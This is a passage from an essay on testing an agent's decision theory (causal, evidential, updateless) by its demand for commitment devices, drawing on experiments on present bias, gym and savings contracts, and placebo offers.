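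People who have read about the puzzle may already have decided what they would do, so the tester needs an unfamiliar version. The tester must also convince participants that the game is real, since anyone could tell a stranger that a coin landed tails and ask for $100.

Being resolute about time does not make an agent updateless either. Skalse and Abate define a resolute agent as one that keeps the discount weights it had at the start. Such an agent still considers only what can happen from its present position, so once it had seen tails, it would give no weight to what would have happened on heads.

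### Broken plans and new information

The tester should compare what a traveller does with what she had planned to do in that same situation. If she says she will pay, but finds on arrival that her bank has failed, then not paying does not necessarily break her plan.

Economists use two conditions to make this comparison precise. *A Dynamic Ellsberg Urn Experiment* (Dominiak, Dürsch and Lefort, 2009) states both in terms of bets. Dynamic consistency requires that if two bets pay the same unless some event happens, the agent ranks them the same way before and after learning that the event has happened. Consequentialism requires the agent to ignore branches that can no longer occur, so once it knows that the event has happened, it should be indifferent between any two bets that pay the same given that event. An agent that satisfies both conditions must maximise expected utility and update its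 beliefs by Bayes' rule.

This definition of dynamic consistency is narrower than the everyday idea of keeping to a plan, and it doesn't cover counterfactual mugging. A policy of paying Omega wins $10,000 on heads and loses $100 on tails, while a policy of refusing yields nothing either way. Because the outcomes of the two policies differ on heads as well as on tails, the condition doesn't apply to them after tails. An updateful agent can therefore satisfy both dynamic consistency and consequentialism and still refuse to pay the $100 that it would have planned to pay. The updateless agent violates consequentialism by paying.

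Without a predictor, an updateless agent that maximises expected utility makes the same choices as an updateful one, because the best policy already responds to news as an agent using Bayes' rule would. Ordinary gambles can therefore reveal something about how people treat possibilities that have been ruled out only if their preferences depart from expected utility. Many people's preferences do, and economists have designed experiments around two well-known departures.

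### Two-stage lotteries

Many people prefer £30 for certain to an 80% chance of £50, but prefer a 20% chance of £50 to a 25% chance of £30. Expected utility theory rules out this combination, because dividing both probabilities by four should not change which option is better. Economists call this pattern the common ratio effect.

The effect can make people abandon a plan. Suppose a woman has a 75% chance of getting nothing and a 25% chance of being allowed to choose between £30 for certain and an 80% chance of £50. Beforehand, she plans to gamble, because she prefers a 20% chance of £50 overall to a 25% chance of £30. If she gets to choose, she now prefers the certain £30.

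In *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998) used real money to test four principles of dynamic choice. Anyone who shows the common ratio effect must violate at least one of them. The experiment found violations of timing independence, which requires people to make the same choice whether they commit to it before an earlier risk is resolved or choose afterwards. Different groups faced different versions of the problem, so the result shows that timing affects choices, but not that any particular person made a plan and broke it.

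Separability, a principle very close to consequentialism, requires people to ignore branches they can no longer reach. Mark Machina argued in 1989 that people who show the common ratio effect need not obey it. On his account, they judge each option as part of the whole lottery they originally faced, including the risks they have already survived. The woman who reaches the second stage therefore gambles as she planned, much as an updateless agent would.

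Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer (2010), in *Are Bygones Bygones?*, tested separability by giving each participant one choice for real money, between £8 for certain and an 80% chance of £14. One group faced no earlier risk. Participants in a second group first picked one of eight squares and left with nothing if it was one of six losing squares. Those in a third group picked six of eight squares and left with nothing if they included the only losing square. Both of these groups had a 25% chance of reaching the choice. Machina's account predicts that participants who survived the earlier risk would gamble more often than the first group. Psychological research on mood suggests the opposite, since people who have just been lucky may be less willing to take another risk. The experiment found no evidence that earlier risks affected the choice. The two influences might have cancelled out, but a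 simpler explanation is that the survivors disregarded the earlier risk once it had passed, as updateful agents do.

#### Do people foresee their change of mind?

Hey and Lotito gave 50 students at the University of York twelve decision problems and recorded their choices and their bids to play. In one problem, the student could leave before the first stage for a 25% chance of £31 and a 75% chance of £1. Leaving pays £1 more, whatever happens, than going on and taking the £30.

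Suppose a student would most like to go on and gamble for the £50, but will want the certain £30 if she gets that far. If she is naive, she turns down the exit and then takes the £30, which leaves her £1 worse off than if she had taken the exit. If she is sophisticated, she takes the exit. If she is resolute, she goes on and gambles.

The best-fitting description was naive for 25 students, resolute for 20 and sophisticated for only 5. Many students may have had expected-utility preferences, which never produce a reversal. Among the 28 whose preferences clearly differed from expected utility, 15 were naive, 12 were resolute and 1 was sophisticated. If these proportions held generally, few people would see any reason to buy a commitment device, regardless of how many take up real commitment contracts.

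The totals make the classification of individual students look much more certain than it is. People asked the same question twice in such experiments give different answers roughly 25–35% of the time, so Hey and Lotito had to fit a statistical model to 24 noisy responses from each student. For one student, the model estimated a 63% chance of being naive, 31% of being sophisticated and 6% of being resolute. The large number of resolute students surprised the experimenters, who suspected that 15 minutes of compulsory practice on each set of problems had helped the students choose a strategy and stick to it.

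*Dynamic decision making* (Hey and Panaccione, 2011) used a different task and found different proportions. Participants divided a sum of money in two successive decisions, with a chance event in between. Most were resolute, a significant minority were sophisticated, and rather few were naive. Both experiments found many resolute people, so someone who keeps to a plan without buying a commitment device need not be updateless.

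Some people seem to place a negative value on commitment. In *Dynamic Choice and Timing-Independence*, Hey and Paradiso (1999) asked 40 students to bid for two-stage lotteries. In one problem, the average bid was £4.51 when the students could choose after the first stage, but £2.42 when they had to fix their choice beforehand. Their average willingness to pay for commitment was therefore −£2.09. In two other problems it was −£1.37 and −£3.71.

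The way the experimenters presented the commitment must also have affected these bids, because a dislike of being bound cannot fully explain them. The students bid £3.92 on average for a single choice between the same two lotteries, even though they also had to make that choice before any of the risk played out.

### Bets on an urn

The other departure from expected utility is ambiguity aversion, a reluctance to bet on unknown probabilities. Dominiak and colleagues filled a bucket with 30 balls, of which 10 were yellow and 20 were blue or green in unknown proportions. Participants chose first between a bet on yellow and a bet on blue, then between a bet on "yellow or green" and a bet on "blue or green". A winning bet paid €4.

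An ambiguity-averse person bets on yellow rather than blue, and on "blue or green" rather than "yellow or green", because she knows that the chances of winning the bets she picks are one third and two thirds. If she then learns that the ball is not green, "yellow or green" can win only if the ball is yellow, and "blue or green" only if it is blue, so the second choice becomes the same as the first. If she ignores what would have happened had the ball been green, and still prefers yellow to blue, she must switch to "yellow or green". If she sticks to "blue or green", she satisfies dynamic consistency but lets a colour the ball cannot be influence her choice.

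Of the 84 people in the analysis, 77.4% satisfied consequentialism and 32.1% satisfied dynamic consistency. Random answers would have satisfied these conditions 50% and 25% of the time, respectively. The 46 ambiguity-averse people are the most informative group because they could not satisfy both conditions. Of these, 35 satisfied only consequentialism, 6 satisfied only dynamic consistency and 5 satisfied neither. *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism* reports a later urn experiment in which people again violated dynamic consistency more often than consequentialism, this time about twice as often.

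Most of the ambiguity-averse participants thus treated information as an updateful agent would. The evidence that they abandoned plans is weaker. Dominiak and colleagues had participants mark all their bets on one sheet before anyone drew a ball. Each question had its own draw, and for the later questions the experimenters promised to keep drawing until they got a ball that was not green. Nobody had to decide whether to carry out an earlier bet after hearing news about it. A participant could reasonably have seen the later questions as new bets in which green had never been possible.

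### Money now or money later

Economists often test for dynamic inconsistency by asking people, on a single day, to choose between two payments that are due soon and between the same two payments further in the future. Someone who is willing to wait for the later payment only when both are distant seems likely to change her mind as they approach. In *Time Consistency*, Halevy (2015) checked whether people with such preferences do change their minds.

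He asked first-year students at the University of British Columbia how much they would need to be paid to wait a week for $100, both for a wait starting immediately and for one starting in four weeks. Four weeks later, they answered again for the wait that was about to start. A coin toss then determined which of their two answers about that week counted, so the students had a reason to take both seriously.

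These answers distinguish three properties. A student's choices are stationary if both answers on the first day are the same. They are time consistent if the student gives the same answer about the later week in advance and when it arrives. They are time invariant if the student demands the same amount on both dates for a wait that starts immediately. Any two of these properties imply the third. The single-day test therefore reveals inconsistency only if people's attitudes to waiting stay the same from one month to the next.

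Of the 117 students in the main analysis, 56 were time consistent in their choices about $100, though 15 of them had given different answers on the first day. Another 25 gave matching answers on the first day but changed their minds later. A test using only the first day's answers would therefore have misclassified 40 of the 117, about 34%. Schwarz gives a case like that of the 15 students, in which a person's preferences about wine on day 10 violate stationarity although their earlier and later selves agree about whether to have it.

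Although 61 students changed their answers, the average amount students demanded for the later week rose only from $104.21 to $104.92. Of the 61, 37 became less patient and 24 became more patient, a split that could plausibly have arisen by chance if both directions were equally likely.

To reduce the chance that students were hedging between the two answers, Halevy ran another version in which only the later answer counted for the later payment, and students did not know beforehand that they would choose again. A similar proportion, 25 of 59, were time consistent.

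Some of the students who changed their minds may have run short of cash. In the main experiment, 25 students took the immediate $100 on every line of at least one list, including 18 of the 37 who became less patient. A student who unexpectedly needs money for rent can have a good reason to abandon an earlier choice, and a contract that prevented this would do harm. A reversal is much better evidence of dynamic inconsistency if it would have happened whatever the student learned in the meantime, because the student could then have predicted it.

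### Inferring utilities from behaviour

In the hitchhiker problem, the tester knows what the traveller wants. But a tester usually has to infer an agent's utilities from the same behaviour he uses to identify its type. Inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, infers what an agent wants from what it does. Skalse and Abate ask how much an observer could learn this way from unlimited data about an agent that does not discount exponentially. They assume that the observer already knows how the agent discounts and whether it is naive, sophisticated or resolute. In their model, the agent usually picks the option it values most but sometimes errs, and each episode ends within a fixed number of steps.

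The paper shows that, for naive and sophisticated agents, two sets of utilities produce the same behaviour exactly when switching from one to the other shifts the values of all the available actions in each situation by the same amount. The shift may differ between situations. The paper has no equivalent result for resolute agents, which may act differently in the same situation depending on how long they took to reach it.

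For all three types, though, they prove that behaviour does not generally reveal what the agent would do if it discounted differently. In nearly every environment of this kind, any set of utilities can be replaced by another that produces the same behaviour under the agent's actual discounting, but different behaviour under discounting that gives the next step a different weight. An observer who also had to work out the agent's type would face a harder task.

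A change to the gym example shows the difficulty. Suppose exercise costs a second sophisticated woman only 1 unit but never brings her any benefit. Once she has a membership, exercising is worth −1 to her, as it was to the first woman, so she too stays at home from the start and the two behave identically. If they gave every moment equal weight, the first would buy the membership and exercise, for a total of −1 − 16 + 30 = 13, while the second would still stay at home.

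An observer could tell the two women apart by offering a contract to buy the membership and exercise. The first woman would pay up to 1 unit for it, but it would be worth −1 − 1/2 = −1.5 to the second. Offering commitment devices can therefore reveal utilities that the women's ordinary behaviour does not, but it cannot reveal everything, because the theorem also applies to the new environment created by adding the contract.

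## What experiments on people show about demand for commitment

A woman who buys a contract that forces her to exercise seems to reveal that she expects to stay at home otherwise. Economists have long drawn this inference, and since the early 2000s they have tested it by offering people real commitment devices for saving, exercise, work and sobriety. These experiments show how well buying a device indicates that the buyer foresees a change of mind. They cannot distinguish a CDT agent from an EDT or updateless one, because none of them involves a predictor.

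### Present bias

The standard model behind the inference is present bias, a simpler relative of hyperbolic discounting. On top of any ordinary discounting, the agent multiplies the value of everything after the present moment by a factor β between 0 and 1. In symbols, she maximises

u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …)

where u₀ is her utility now, u₁ is her utility one period later, and δ is the ordinary discount factor. When she compares two future dates, both carry the factor β, so it makes no difference. It matters only when one of the dates is today.

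Suppose a gym visit takes $6 worth of effort from a woman on the day and brings her $10 worth of health later. Her β is 0.5 and her δ is 1. The day before, the effort and the benefit are both in the future, so she values the visit at 0.5 × ($10 − $6) = $2 and wants to go. On the day, she values it at 0.5 × $10 − $6 = −$1 and stays home. If she foresees this the day before, she will pay up to $2 immediately for a contract that makes her go, or agree to a later bill of up to $4.

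Her forecast depends on the β she believes her later self will have, which economists write as β̃. If she thinks it will be 0.8, she expects to value the visit at 0.8 × $10 − $6 = $2 on the day. So she expects to go and won't pay for the contract, even though she knows she has some present bias. In this example, she buys the contract only if β̃ is below 0.6.

Even a woman who foresees her inconsistency exactly may refuse a contract that makes her exercise every day, because on some days exercising isn't worth the effort. *Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2019) shows how quickly this uncertainty removes the demand for commitment. In a version of its example, the effort costs anywhere from $0 to $10 with equal probability, the benefit is $8, and β̃ is 0.8. If the woman is free, she expects to go whenever the effort costs less than $6.40. That happens on 64% of days and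 gains her an average of $4.80 each time, so V(free) is about $3.07. If the contract makes her go every day, V(bound) is only $8 − $5 = $3, so she turns it down.

The model therefore predicts little demand for commitment in many ordinary settings, yet people often accept commitment contracts. Carrera and colleagues collected 33 studies of how often people take them up. The rates ranged from under 10% to 93%, and averaged 37% for contracts that impose a penalty and 45% for those that remove an option.

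### Savings accounts and work tasks

In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) report an early field test with a rural bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao. They first asked 1,777 current and former clients whether they would prefer 200 pesos today or 300 in a month, and then 200 pesos in six months or 300 in seven. About 27.5% were more patient about the distant choice than the near one, as present bias predicts. A month later, the bank offered 710 of the clients an account that locked up their deposits until a date or a total that they chose. The account paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary one, so clients earned nothing extra for accepting the lock. Of those offered the account, 202 (28.4%) opened one.

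Women who had given present-biased answers were significantly more likely to open the account. Men showed a similar pattern, but it was too weak to rule out chance. This was the first field evidence linking reversals in survey answers to a decision to commit, and it supports the economists' inference. But the link was fragile. Parallel questions about rice and ice cream did not predict who would open an account, although ice cream is the more obvious temptation. And 19.8% of the clients reversed in the opposite direction, patient now and impatient later, which Ashraf and colleagues attributed mostly to noise. If noise produces that many reversals in one direction, it probably accounts for a good share of the present-biased ones too.

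Of the 202 clients who opened an account, 167 also paid the bank a small fee for a locked box, to which the bank kept the key. Some may have bought the box for convenience rather than commitment, since it was easy to break open and let them put aside small sums without a daily trip to the bank. After a year, Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation, found that only about half the clients had deposited money in their accounts.

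In *Working Over Time* (2015), Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger had participants divide unpleasant tasks between dates, then offered to hold them to their earlier choices. When the commitment was free, 59% accepted. Carrera and colleagues report that demand fell substantially once it had even a small price. Many of those who accepted the free offer may have been close to indifferent, like an updateless traveller who takes a bank order because it is free.

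A price does not always have this effect. Frank Schilbach let people in India choose between a guaranteed payment and the same payment only if they stayed sober. Between 31% and 55% chose the conditional payment, and Schilbach did not find the collapse in demand that Augenblick and colleagues had. But continued demand at a positive price does not prove that buyers want to be bound, because a small fee deters only those who slightly overestimate a contract's value. If a worthless contract costs a quarter, someone who overvalues it by five cents will stop buying it, but someone who overvalues it by $20 will not.

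### An experiment with 1,248 gym members

Carrera and colleagues measured people's inconsistency separately from their purchases so that they could compare the two. They recruited 1,248 members of a gym in a large Midwestern city, questioned them online, and then recorded their visits for four weeks. Each member chose between $80 for certain and $80 only if they went to the gym at least 12 times. The conditional payment could never be worth more in cash than the certain one, so its only advantage was the pressure it put on the member to go. Forty-nine percent chose it. In the first two of the experiment's three waves, members also made this choice with other targets, and 64% chose the conditional payment when the target was 8 visits and 32% when it was 16.

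The experimenters also gave the 12-visit contract to some members at random, and it led those who had said they wanted it to make about 3.5 more visits. In most earlier studies, the researchers would have stopped there and concluded that about half the members knew they had a self-control problem and had chosen the contract to address it.

Carrera and colleagues asked members to forecast their visits at several rates of pay per visit and to value each pay scheme. Someone who expects to go eight times, and doesn't want to change her later behaviour, should value an extra $1 per visit at about $8. If she values it at more, the excess is what she would pay for its influence on her later behaviour. At $1 per visit, members expected to go 12.9 times on average but valued the scheme at $18.30. Part of that excess seems to reflect a liking for any incentive at all, so the researchers preferred a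 measure that left out the first dollar. On that measure, members valued the change in their behaviour at an average of $1.20 for each further dollar per visit.

This premium measures foreseen inconsistency more directly than a yes or no to a contract does, but it hardly predicted who took one. Members whose premium was one standard deviation higher were only about 2 percentage points more likely to sign up. Estimates of β were also similar for those who signed up and for the whole sample. Actual β was 0.55 and perceived β̃ was 0.84 for the whole sample, compared with 0.50 and 0.81 for those who took the 12-visit contract. Members who overestimated their future attendance the most were, if anything, keener on the contracts.

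#### Better self-knowledge lowered demand

If people buy commitment because they foresee their inconsistency, showing them more evidence of it should make them buy more. In the last two waves, the experimenters showed a random half of the members a graph of their own visits over the previous 20 weeks, asked them to estimate their weekly average, and then told them that earlier participants had overestimated their attendance by about one visit a week.

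Members who received the information became more aware of their present bias. Their perceived β̃ was 0.78, compared with 0.86 among members who received no information, and the premium rose by $1.36 from an average of $0.66. But take-up of the contracts for more attendance fell by 8 percentage points, from 52%.

Uncertain costs can explain the fall. A member who learns that she will skip the gym more often than she thought has more reason to want help, but also more reason to expect that she will miss the target and lose the $80. If the second reason outweighs the first, a penalty contract becomes less attractive to her. Of the members who wanted the 12-visit contract and received it, 35% missed the target. The researchers estimate that taking it left people $18.69 worse off on average, after allowing for the health benefits of the extra exercise.

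This explains why informed people bought less, but not why so many people bought at all, since under the same model most of them should have refused.

### The opposite contract as a placebo offer

The members also chose between $80 for certain and $80 only if they went to the gym 11 times or fewer. The second option is of no use to anyone who worries about being too lazy to exercise, yet nearly a third of the members chose it.

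| Threshold over four weeks | Took the contract to reach it | Took the contract to stay below it | Took the second, among those who took the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 visits | 64% | 34% | 47% |
| 12 visits | 49% | 31% | 43% |
| 16 visits | 32% | 27% | 43% |

The contract to attend less is a placebo offer, meaning a commitment to an option that the hypothesis under test gives no reason to want. The two contracts came from the same researchers, had the same $80 at stake and used nearly the same wording, but only the contract to attend more should appeal to somebody who foresees skipping the gym. Whatever led people to take the placebo could also have led them to take the contract to attend more.

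A few members may have wanted to exercise less, perhaps because the gym took time away from work. But a person with that problem should avoid the contract to attend more. Foreseeing a single inconsistency can't give anyone a reason to want both contracts, so people who took one should have been less likely to take the other. They were in fact more likely to take it. At the 12-visit threshold, 43% of those who took the contract to attend more also took the contract to attend less, compared with 31% of all members.

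Carrera and colleagues suggest two explanations. Some people may like to say yes, feel pressure to do so, or trust that researchers wouldn't offer a bad deal. Others may overestimate or underestimate what a contract is worth to them. These errors do not cancel out when the choice is yes or no. Suppose that 5% of people want a contract and everyone chooses wrongly 10% of the time. Then 4.5% of people buy it because they want it and 9.5% buy it by mistake, so only about a third of buyers want the contract, and that share shrinks further if fewer people want it to begin with.

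The obvious objections to the result are weak. Inattention explains little, because take-up of the placebo, the contract for 11 or fewer visits, fell only from 31% to 30% when the researchers left out the few members who had failed a check of attention or understanding, or had turned down free money. Members did not just confuse the two contracts, since those who expected to go often thought they would probably meet the target for frequent visits and probably exceed the placebo's limit. A member who was sure to go only four times could have taken the placebo at no risk, but members who expected to exceed its limit by several visits took it nearly as often as everyone else.

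Subtracting the placebo's 31% from the 49% leaves 18%, which is the share of members with a real wish to be bound only if indiscriminate buyers took the two contracts equally often and nobody had a good reason to take the placebo. Discarding everyone who took both contracts does not isolate the real buyers either, because somebody who chooses carelessly will often take just one by luck. About 28% of members took only the contract to attend more, and Carrera and colleagues found no sign that their premium was higher. The placebo shows how much indiscriminate buying there is in a group without identifying which purchases were indiscriminate.

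The amount may well differ elsewhere. Members were risking the experimenters' $80, and people are warier with their own money. Across the 33 studies, average take-up of penalty contracts was 22% when people staked their own money and 47% when they staked money the researchers had given them. Higher stakes might also make people think harder, which this experiment did not test. But its participants were unusually good with numbers, so there is no reason to think they were more confused than the subjects of other studies. FORRT's *Who Chooses Commitment?*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a 2024 check that confirmed the main results, though rechecking the same data cannot show whether other gyms would produce them.

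Only 17 of the 33 studies mention confusion, social pressure or similar explanations for take-up. Without a placebo offer, we cannot tell how much of the take-up in these studies reflects a wish for commitment.

### Buyers who half understand themselves

A person can have a good reason to commit and still choose the wrong commitment. In *When Commitment Fails*, John (2019) offered low-income bank clients in the Philippines a savings account with regular instalments, letting them choose their own savings plan and penalty for missed payments. The account raised savings considerably on average, but 55% of the clients who took it defaulted and lost money.

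John's explanation is that many clients set penalties too low to change their behaviour. The woman whose gym visit costs $6 and brings $10 shows how this can happen. With a β of 0.5, she will go only if the penalty for staying at home is at least $2, since 0.5 × ($10 + $2) = $6. If she believes her β is 0.55, she expects to stay at home without a contract, but calculates that a penalty of 91 cents is enough to make her go. She signs a contract with a $1 penalty, stays at home anyway, and loses the dollar.

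John's data fit this explanation. Clients who scored higher on measures of sophisticated present bias were less likely to open the account and less likely to default, and they chose larger penalties. This would mean that people only partly aware of their bias were overrepresented among the buyers, while fully aware people didn't buy unless they could find a contract strong enough to make them follow through.

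Some groups of buyers usually keep their commitments. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Do You Know Your Future Self?* (2022) describes a study in which workers met the targets they had set themselves 97% of the time. They seem to have used the contracts to hold themselves to a minimum and avoid going home early, rather than to achieve more than usual.

About a third of the participants in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice* (Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger, 2019) accepted a commitment to their earlier choice of food, but those with the most inconsistent preferences were the least likely to ask for it, according to *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (DiTraglia, McIntosh and colleagues, 2026). Earlier studies by Ashraf and colleagues and by Augenblick and colleagues found the opposite, with greater measured impatience going with more demand for commitment. Because the relation between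 a trait and demand for commitment can change direction from one setting to another, a tester has to establish its direction in each setting before drawing any conclusion from that demand.

#### Is the measure of inconsistency at fault?

A weak link between purchases and measured inconsistency could also result from poor measurement of inconsistency. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, once two days ahead and again when the work was about to start. Present bias was far larger when the consequence of a choice was certain as well as immediate. Many experiments carry out only one randomly selected choice, which makes the consequences of each choice uncertain, so the usual estimates of β may miss much of the bias.

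Inferring β from ordinary behaviour is harder still. In *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, which did not appear online until 2025, Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020) prove that an observer can assume any values of β and δ and still find utilities that explain a person's choices perfectly, even if the observer knows that the person is sophisticated. Skalse and Abate proved a similar result about inverse reinforcement learning. The observer can make progress by assuming that certain circumstances affect the person's future utility but not her present utility. But in realistic amounts of data, β and δ have nearly the same effect on choices, so the observer can estimate their product well but each of them separately only badly.

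Abbring and colleagues suggest looking at whether people will restrict their own future choices, because ordinary choices do not capture the reversal of preference that defines present bias. In principle that is a good reason to study commitment, but the gym experiment shows that researchers must separate out other influences on these decisions before using them as evidence.

Present bias may also be only part of what makes people inconsistent. In an experiment on real work, Gibson reports results that contradict the hypothesis that it is the only cause and are consistent with optimism. People who expect next week's tasks to be easier will put work off even if their preferences don't reverse, and will see no need for a contract.

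### What people lose by refusing

If optimism keeps people from buying commitment devices, many of those who would benefit from one should refuse it. DiTraglia and colleagues tested this with about 4,500 customers of a pawnshop lender in Mexico City. A customer hands over something valuable, usually gold, and loses both it and any payments already made if she does not repay the loan in time. Under the standard contract, she can pay whenever she likes. The researchers' alternative required three monthly instalments, with a 2% fee on any late one.

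Researchers assigned one group of borrowers to the standard contract and another to instalments, and let a third group choose. This design shows how instalments would affect people who refuse them. People who would choose instalments have them in both the second and third groups, so any difference in average results between those groups must come from people who would refuse them.

Compulsory instalments cut borrowers' financial costs by 19% and the rate of default by 17.5%, but only 11% of borrowers chose them when given the option. Borrowers who would have refused instalments saved an average of 192 pesos when the lender imposed them, and the researchers found no evidence that those who chose instalments gained more. Impatience alone could explain the refusals only if borrowers had discount rates above 1,000%.

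Overconfidence is a more plausible explanation. Borrowers put their chance of recovering their property at 92% on average, while 44% of the lender's loans ended in default. People who are sure they will repay have no reason to accept a late fee. But the evidence is indirect, because neither measured overconfidence nor measured present bias predicted who chose the instalments. The experiment shows what refusing cost borrowers much more clearly than why they refused. Low take-up did not mean that borrowers could manage without structured payments.

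### From self-control to decision rules

Present bias can occur under any of the four decision rules, so a gym member's contract is not evidence of which one she follows. These experiments also studied people, so the 55% of John's clients who defaulted and the roughly 21% of gym members who took both contracts at the 12-visit threshold don't indicate how often another kind of agent would misjudge itself or say yes out of politeness.

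Indiscriminate buying is a problem for any test that counts purchases, though, and the placebo offer is easy to adapt to tests of decision theory. In Newcomb's problem, the tester can offer a contract that binds the agent to take both boxes, on the same terms as the one-boxing contract and before the predictor makes her prediction. A CDT agent would take both boxes anyway, so the contract is worth nothing to it. An EDT, TDT or updateless agent would lose $979,000 by signing. If an agent pays for both contracts equally readily, neither purchase shows causal reasoning.

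Predictor problems also permit a control that gym contracts lack. A CDT agent wants the one-boxing contract only before the prediction, so offering the same contract afterward serves as a second placebo. If demand is the same after the prediction, it must have another source. The tester can also set informative prices. Almost any price a gym member pays is compatible with the theory, because nobody knows her β in advance. But if the predictor is 99% accurate and the agent cares only about money, a CDT agent should pay at most $979,000 for the contract, and an agent that still buys at $2,000,000 is making a mistake.

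Information should affect demand differently in Newcomb's problem than it did at the gym. Better self-knowledge lowered demand at the gym because a member might have to pay the penalty on a day when staying at home was sensible. In Newcomb's problem, an agent deciding before the prediction foresees no situation in which it would be better off not one-boxing. A CDT agent that thinks it equally likely to take one box or two would pay up to $489,500 for the contract, and one that learns it will certainly take two would pay up to $979,000. If telling an agent the truth about its later choice makes it less willing to buy, the tester has reason to doubt that it bought for the causal theorist's reason.

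## Other reasons to buy a commitment, and how to control for them

An updateless traveller might buy the bank order for reasons unrelated to her decision rule. Meacham faced a similar complication when he asked whether CDT and EDT recommend themselves, meaning whether an agent that follows one of these rules would, by that rule's own standard, choose to keep following it. An agent can want its later self to act differently without doubting its rule. He therefore considers only agents who expect to update by conditionalization (the standard way of revising probabilities on evidence), keep the same utilities, and have almost no chance of deviating from the rule.

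An updateless agent will not buy a commitment if the same three conditions hold, but it can have a reason to buy one if any of them fails.

### Forgetting

In Meacham's example of faulty updating, a woman knows that a coin landed heads, but also knows that she will forget this before she can bet on it. Suppose somebody will pay her $100 tomorrow if she names the right face. Without a commitment, she will have to guess, which is worth $50. A contract that names heads on her behalf is worth $100, so she would pay up to $50 for it today.

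An updateless woman would pay just as much. Given her beliefs before the toss, her best policy is to sign a contract for whichever face she sees, because no policy can make her name a face she has forgotten. A tester can remove forgetting as a motive by giving the agent a reliable written record of everything it has observed. If the agent still wants the contract, it has another reason.

Memory also affects which devices work. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) lists several ways for an agent to bind itself, such as leaving money in escrow, making a public commitment or rewriting its own decision algorithm. It assumes that none of them will bind a later self who doesn't remember the commitment or has different preferences. On Sunday, Sleeping Beauty can commit her Monday and Tuesday selves, but on Monday she can't commit her Tuesday self, who won't remember. This assumption seems right for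 a resolution but too strict for escrow, since the money stays there whether or not she remembers depositing it.

### Changing utilities

Meacham also describes an agent who cares only about the happiness of sentient beings but expects to end up caring only about money. Suppose she plans to give $10,000 to charity next year. She would pay nearly all of it for a deed that transfers the rest now, because she expects the charity to get nothing otherwise.

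Whether an updateless agent needs the deed depends on which utilities she uses to choose. Updatelessness is defined as choosing by earlier beliefs, and the definition doesn't specify whether the utilities are also the earlier ones. If she chooses next year by the utilities she has then, she will keep the money, so she has a reason to buy the deed today. If she chooses by the utilities she started with, as in Meacham's cohesive decision theory, she will give the money away even though she no longer cares about anyone's happiness, and the deed is worth nothing to her. An agent who buys the deed may therefore be updateless about facts but not about values.

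The tester can control for changing values by leaving so little time between the offer and the act that the agent has no reason to expect a change. If a delay is unavoidable, the tester can offer a similar contract, with the same delay, for a choice that involves no predictor and on which all four decision rules agree. An agent that worries only about its decision rule will pay nothing for that contract, so any demand for it measures other worries, including that the agent's values will change.

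It is hard to check afterwards whether an agent's values changed. Strack and Taubinsky (2026), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, examine experiments in which people choose in advance and then choose again after learning something new. They prove that for single-peaked preferences, where people like an option less the further it is from their favourite, such data rule out consistent preferences only if the later ranking of some pair of options is always the reverse of the earlier one, which experiments rarely find.

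Milder reversals are weak evidence of inconsistency. Suppose a man chooses salad a week ahead, but on the day he prefers pizza 60% of the time. He could still be consistent. If pizza is better by $1 on those days and salad is better by $3 on the others, then salad is better by an average of 0.4 × $3 − 0.6 × $1 = $0.60, and he was right to choose it in advance. Strack and Taubinsky show that an experimenter can identify inconsistency where people can put prices on the options. If the man would pay $0.60 in advance to have salad instead of pizza, but his later bids for the same swap average −$0.50, new information alone can't explain the change.

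### Money on different dates

Present bias also makes utilities change predictably over time, and it can make an updateless agent buy a contract. Suppose Omega flips a coin and asks the agent for $100 immediately if it lands tails. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $150 a month later, provided the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails. The agent is updateless about the coin, but it halves the value of everything after the present day.

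The day before the toss, both payments are in the future, so the agent discounts both by half, and a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × (0.5 × $150 − 0.5 × $100) = $12.50. On the day of the toss, the $100 is immediate and counts in full, so the same policy is worth 0.5 × 0.5 × $150 − 0.5 × $100 = −$12.50. The agent now refuses to pay, even though it still gives heads as much weight as tails. If it foresees this and Omega has not yet made its prediction, it will pay up to $12.50 the day before for a contract that makes it hand over the $100.

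If both payments fall on the same date, after the agent's last choice, the factor of 0.5 applies equally to both. A policy of paying is then worth $12.50 on both days, and the updateless agent has no use for the contract. The fee should also be due on that date. Otherwise, a present-biased CDT agent would bid only $12.50 today for a contract worth $25 to it on the payment date.

In *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, Cofone (2026) used this control in an experiment on why people give away personal information. Participants could get a $7 Starbucks voucher by letting a website publish their name and favourite drink, or a $5 voucher without publication. They could choose immediately or wait a week for an email with more details about the website. Every voucher arrived a week after that email, so nobody could get one sooner by giving in to temptation.

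In one group of 120 people, choosing immediately reduced the value of either voucher by $1. Twelve people took the private voucher immediately, and Cofone counts them as paying to commit themselves to privacy. But another 35 paid the same dollar to choose publication immediately, and fear of being tempted to disclose their information can't explain that. Cofone suggests that some people who chose early when it was free just wanted to get the decision over with. The same motive could explain both sets of payments, and putting every payment on one date wouldn't remove it, though it would remove present bias.

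### Slips in carrying out a choice

Meacham's condition about following the rule excludes people like the alcoholic who would enjoy the bar but expects to start drinking there. For the updateless traveller in the desert, each percentage point of doubt that she will follow through adds about $9,790 to the value of the bank order. To find out how much of her bid comes from this doubt, the tester has to measure how often she fails to do what she intends.

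He can't measure this in the hitchhiker problem, because a traveller who keeps her money there may be following her rule correctly. He needs choices that take similar effort but on which all the rules agree, such as whether to pay $1,000 on the spot for a ride worth $1,000,000. If she chooses wrongly in 2 of 100 trials, a 2% slip rate would account for a bid of up to $19,580 for the order. Her true slip rate could be well above 2%, since someone with a 7% rate would make two or fewer mistakes in 100 trials about one time in 39. A 7% rate would account for a bid of almost $69,000. Both figures are far below the $979,010 that a CDT traveller would pay.

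Her bid depends on the slip rate she expects, which may be higher than the true one. The tester should tell her the measured rate before offering her the order. Alternatively, he can ask her to predict her slip rate, then use the higher of the predicted and measured rates.

### Convincing someone who cannot predict the agent

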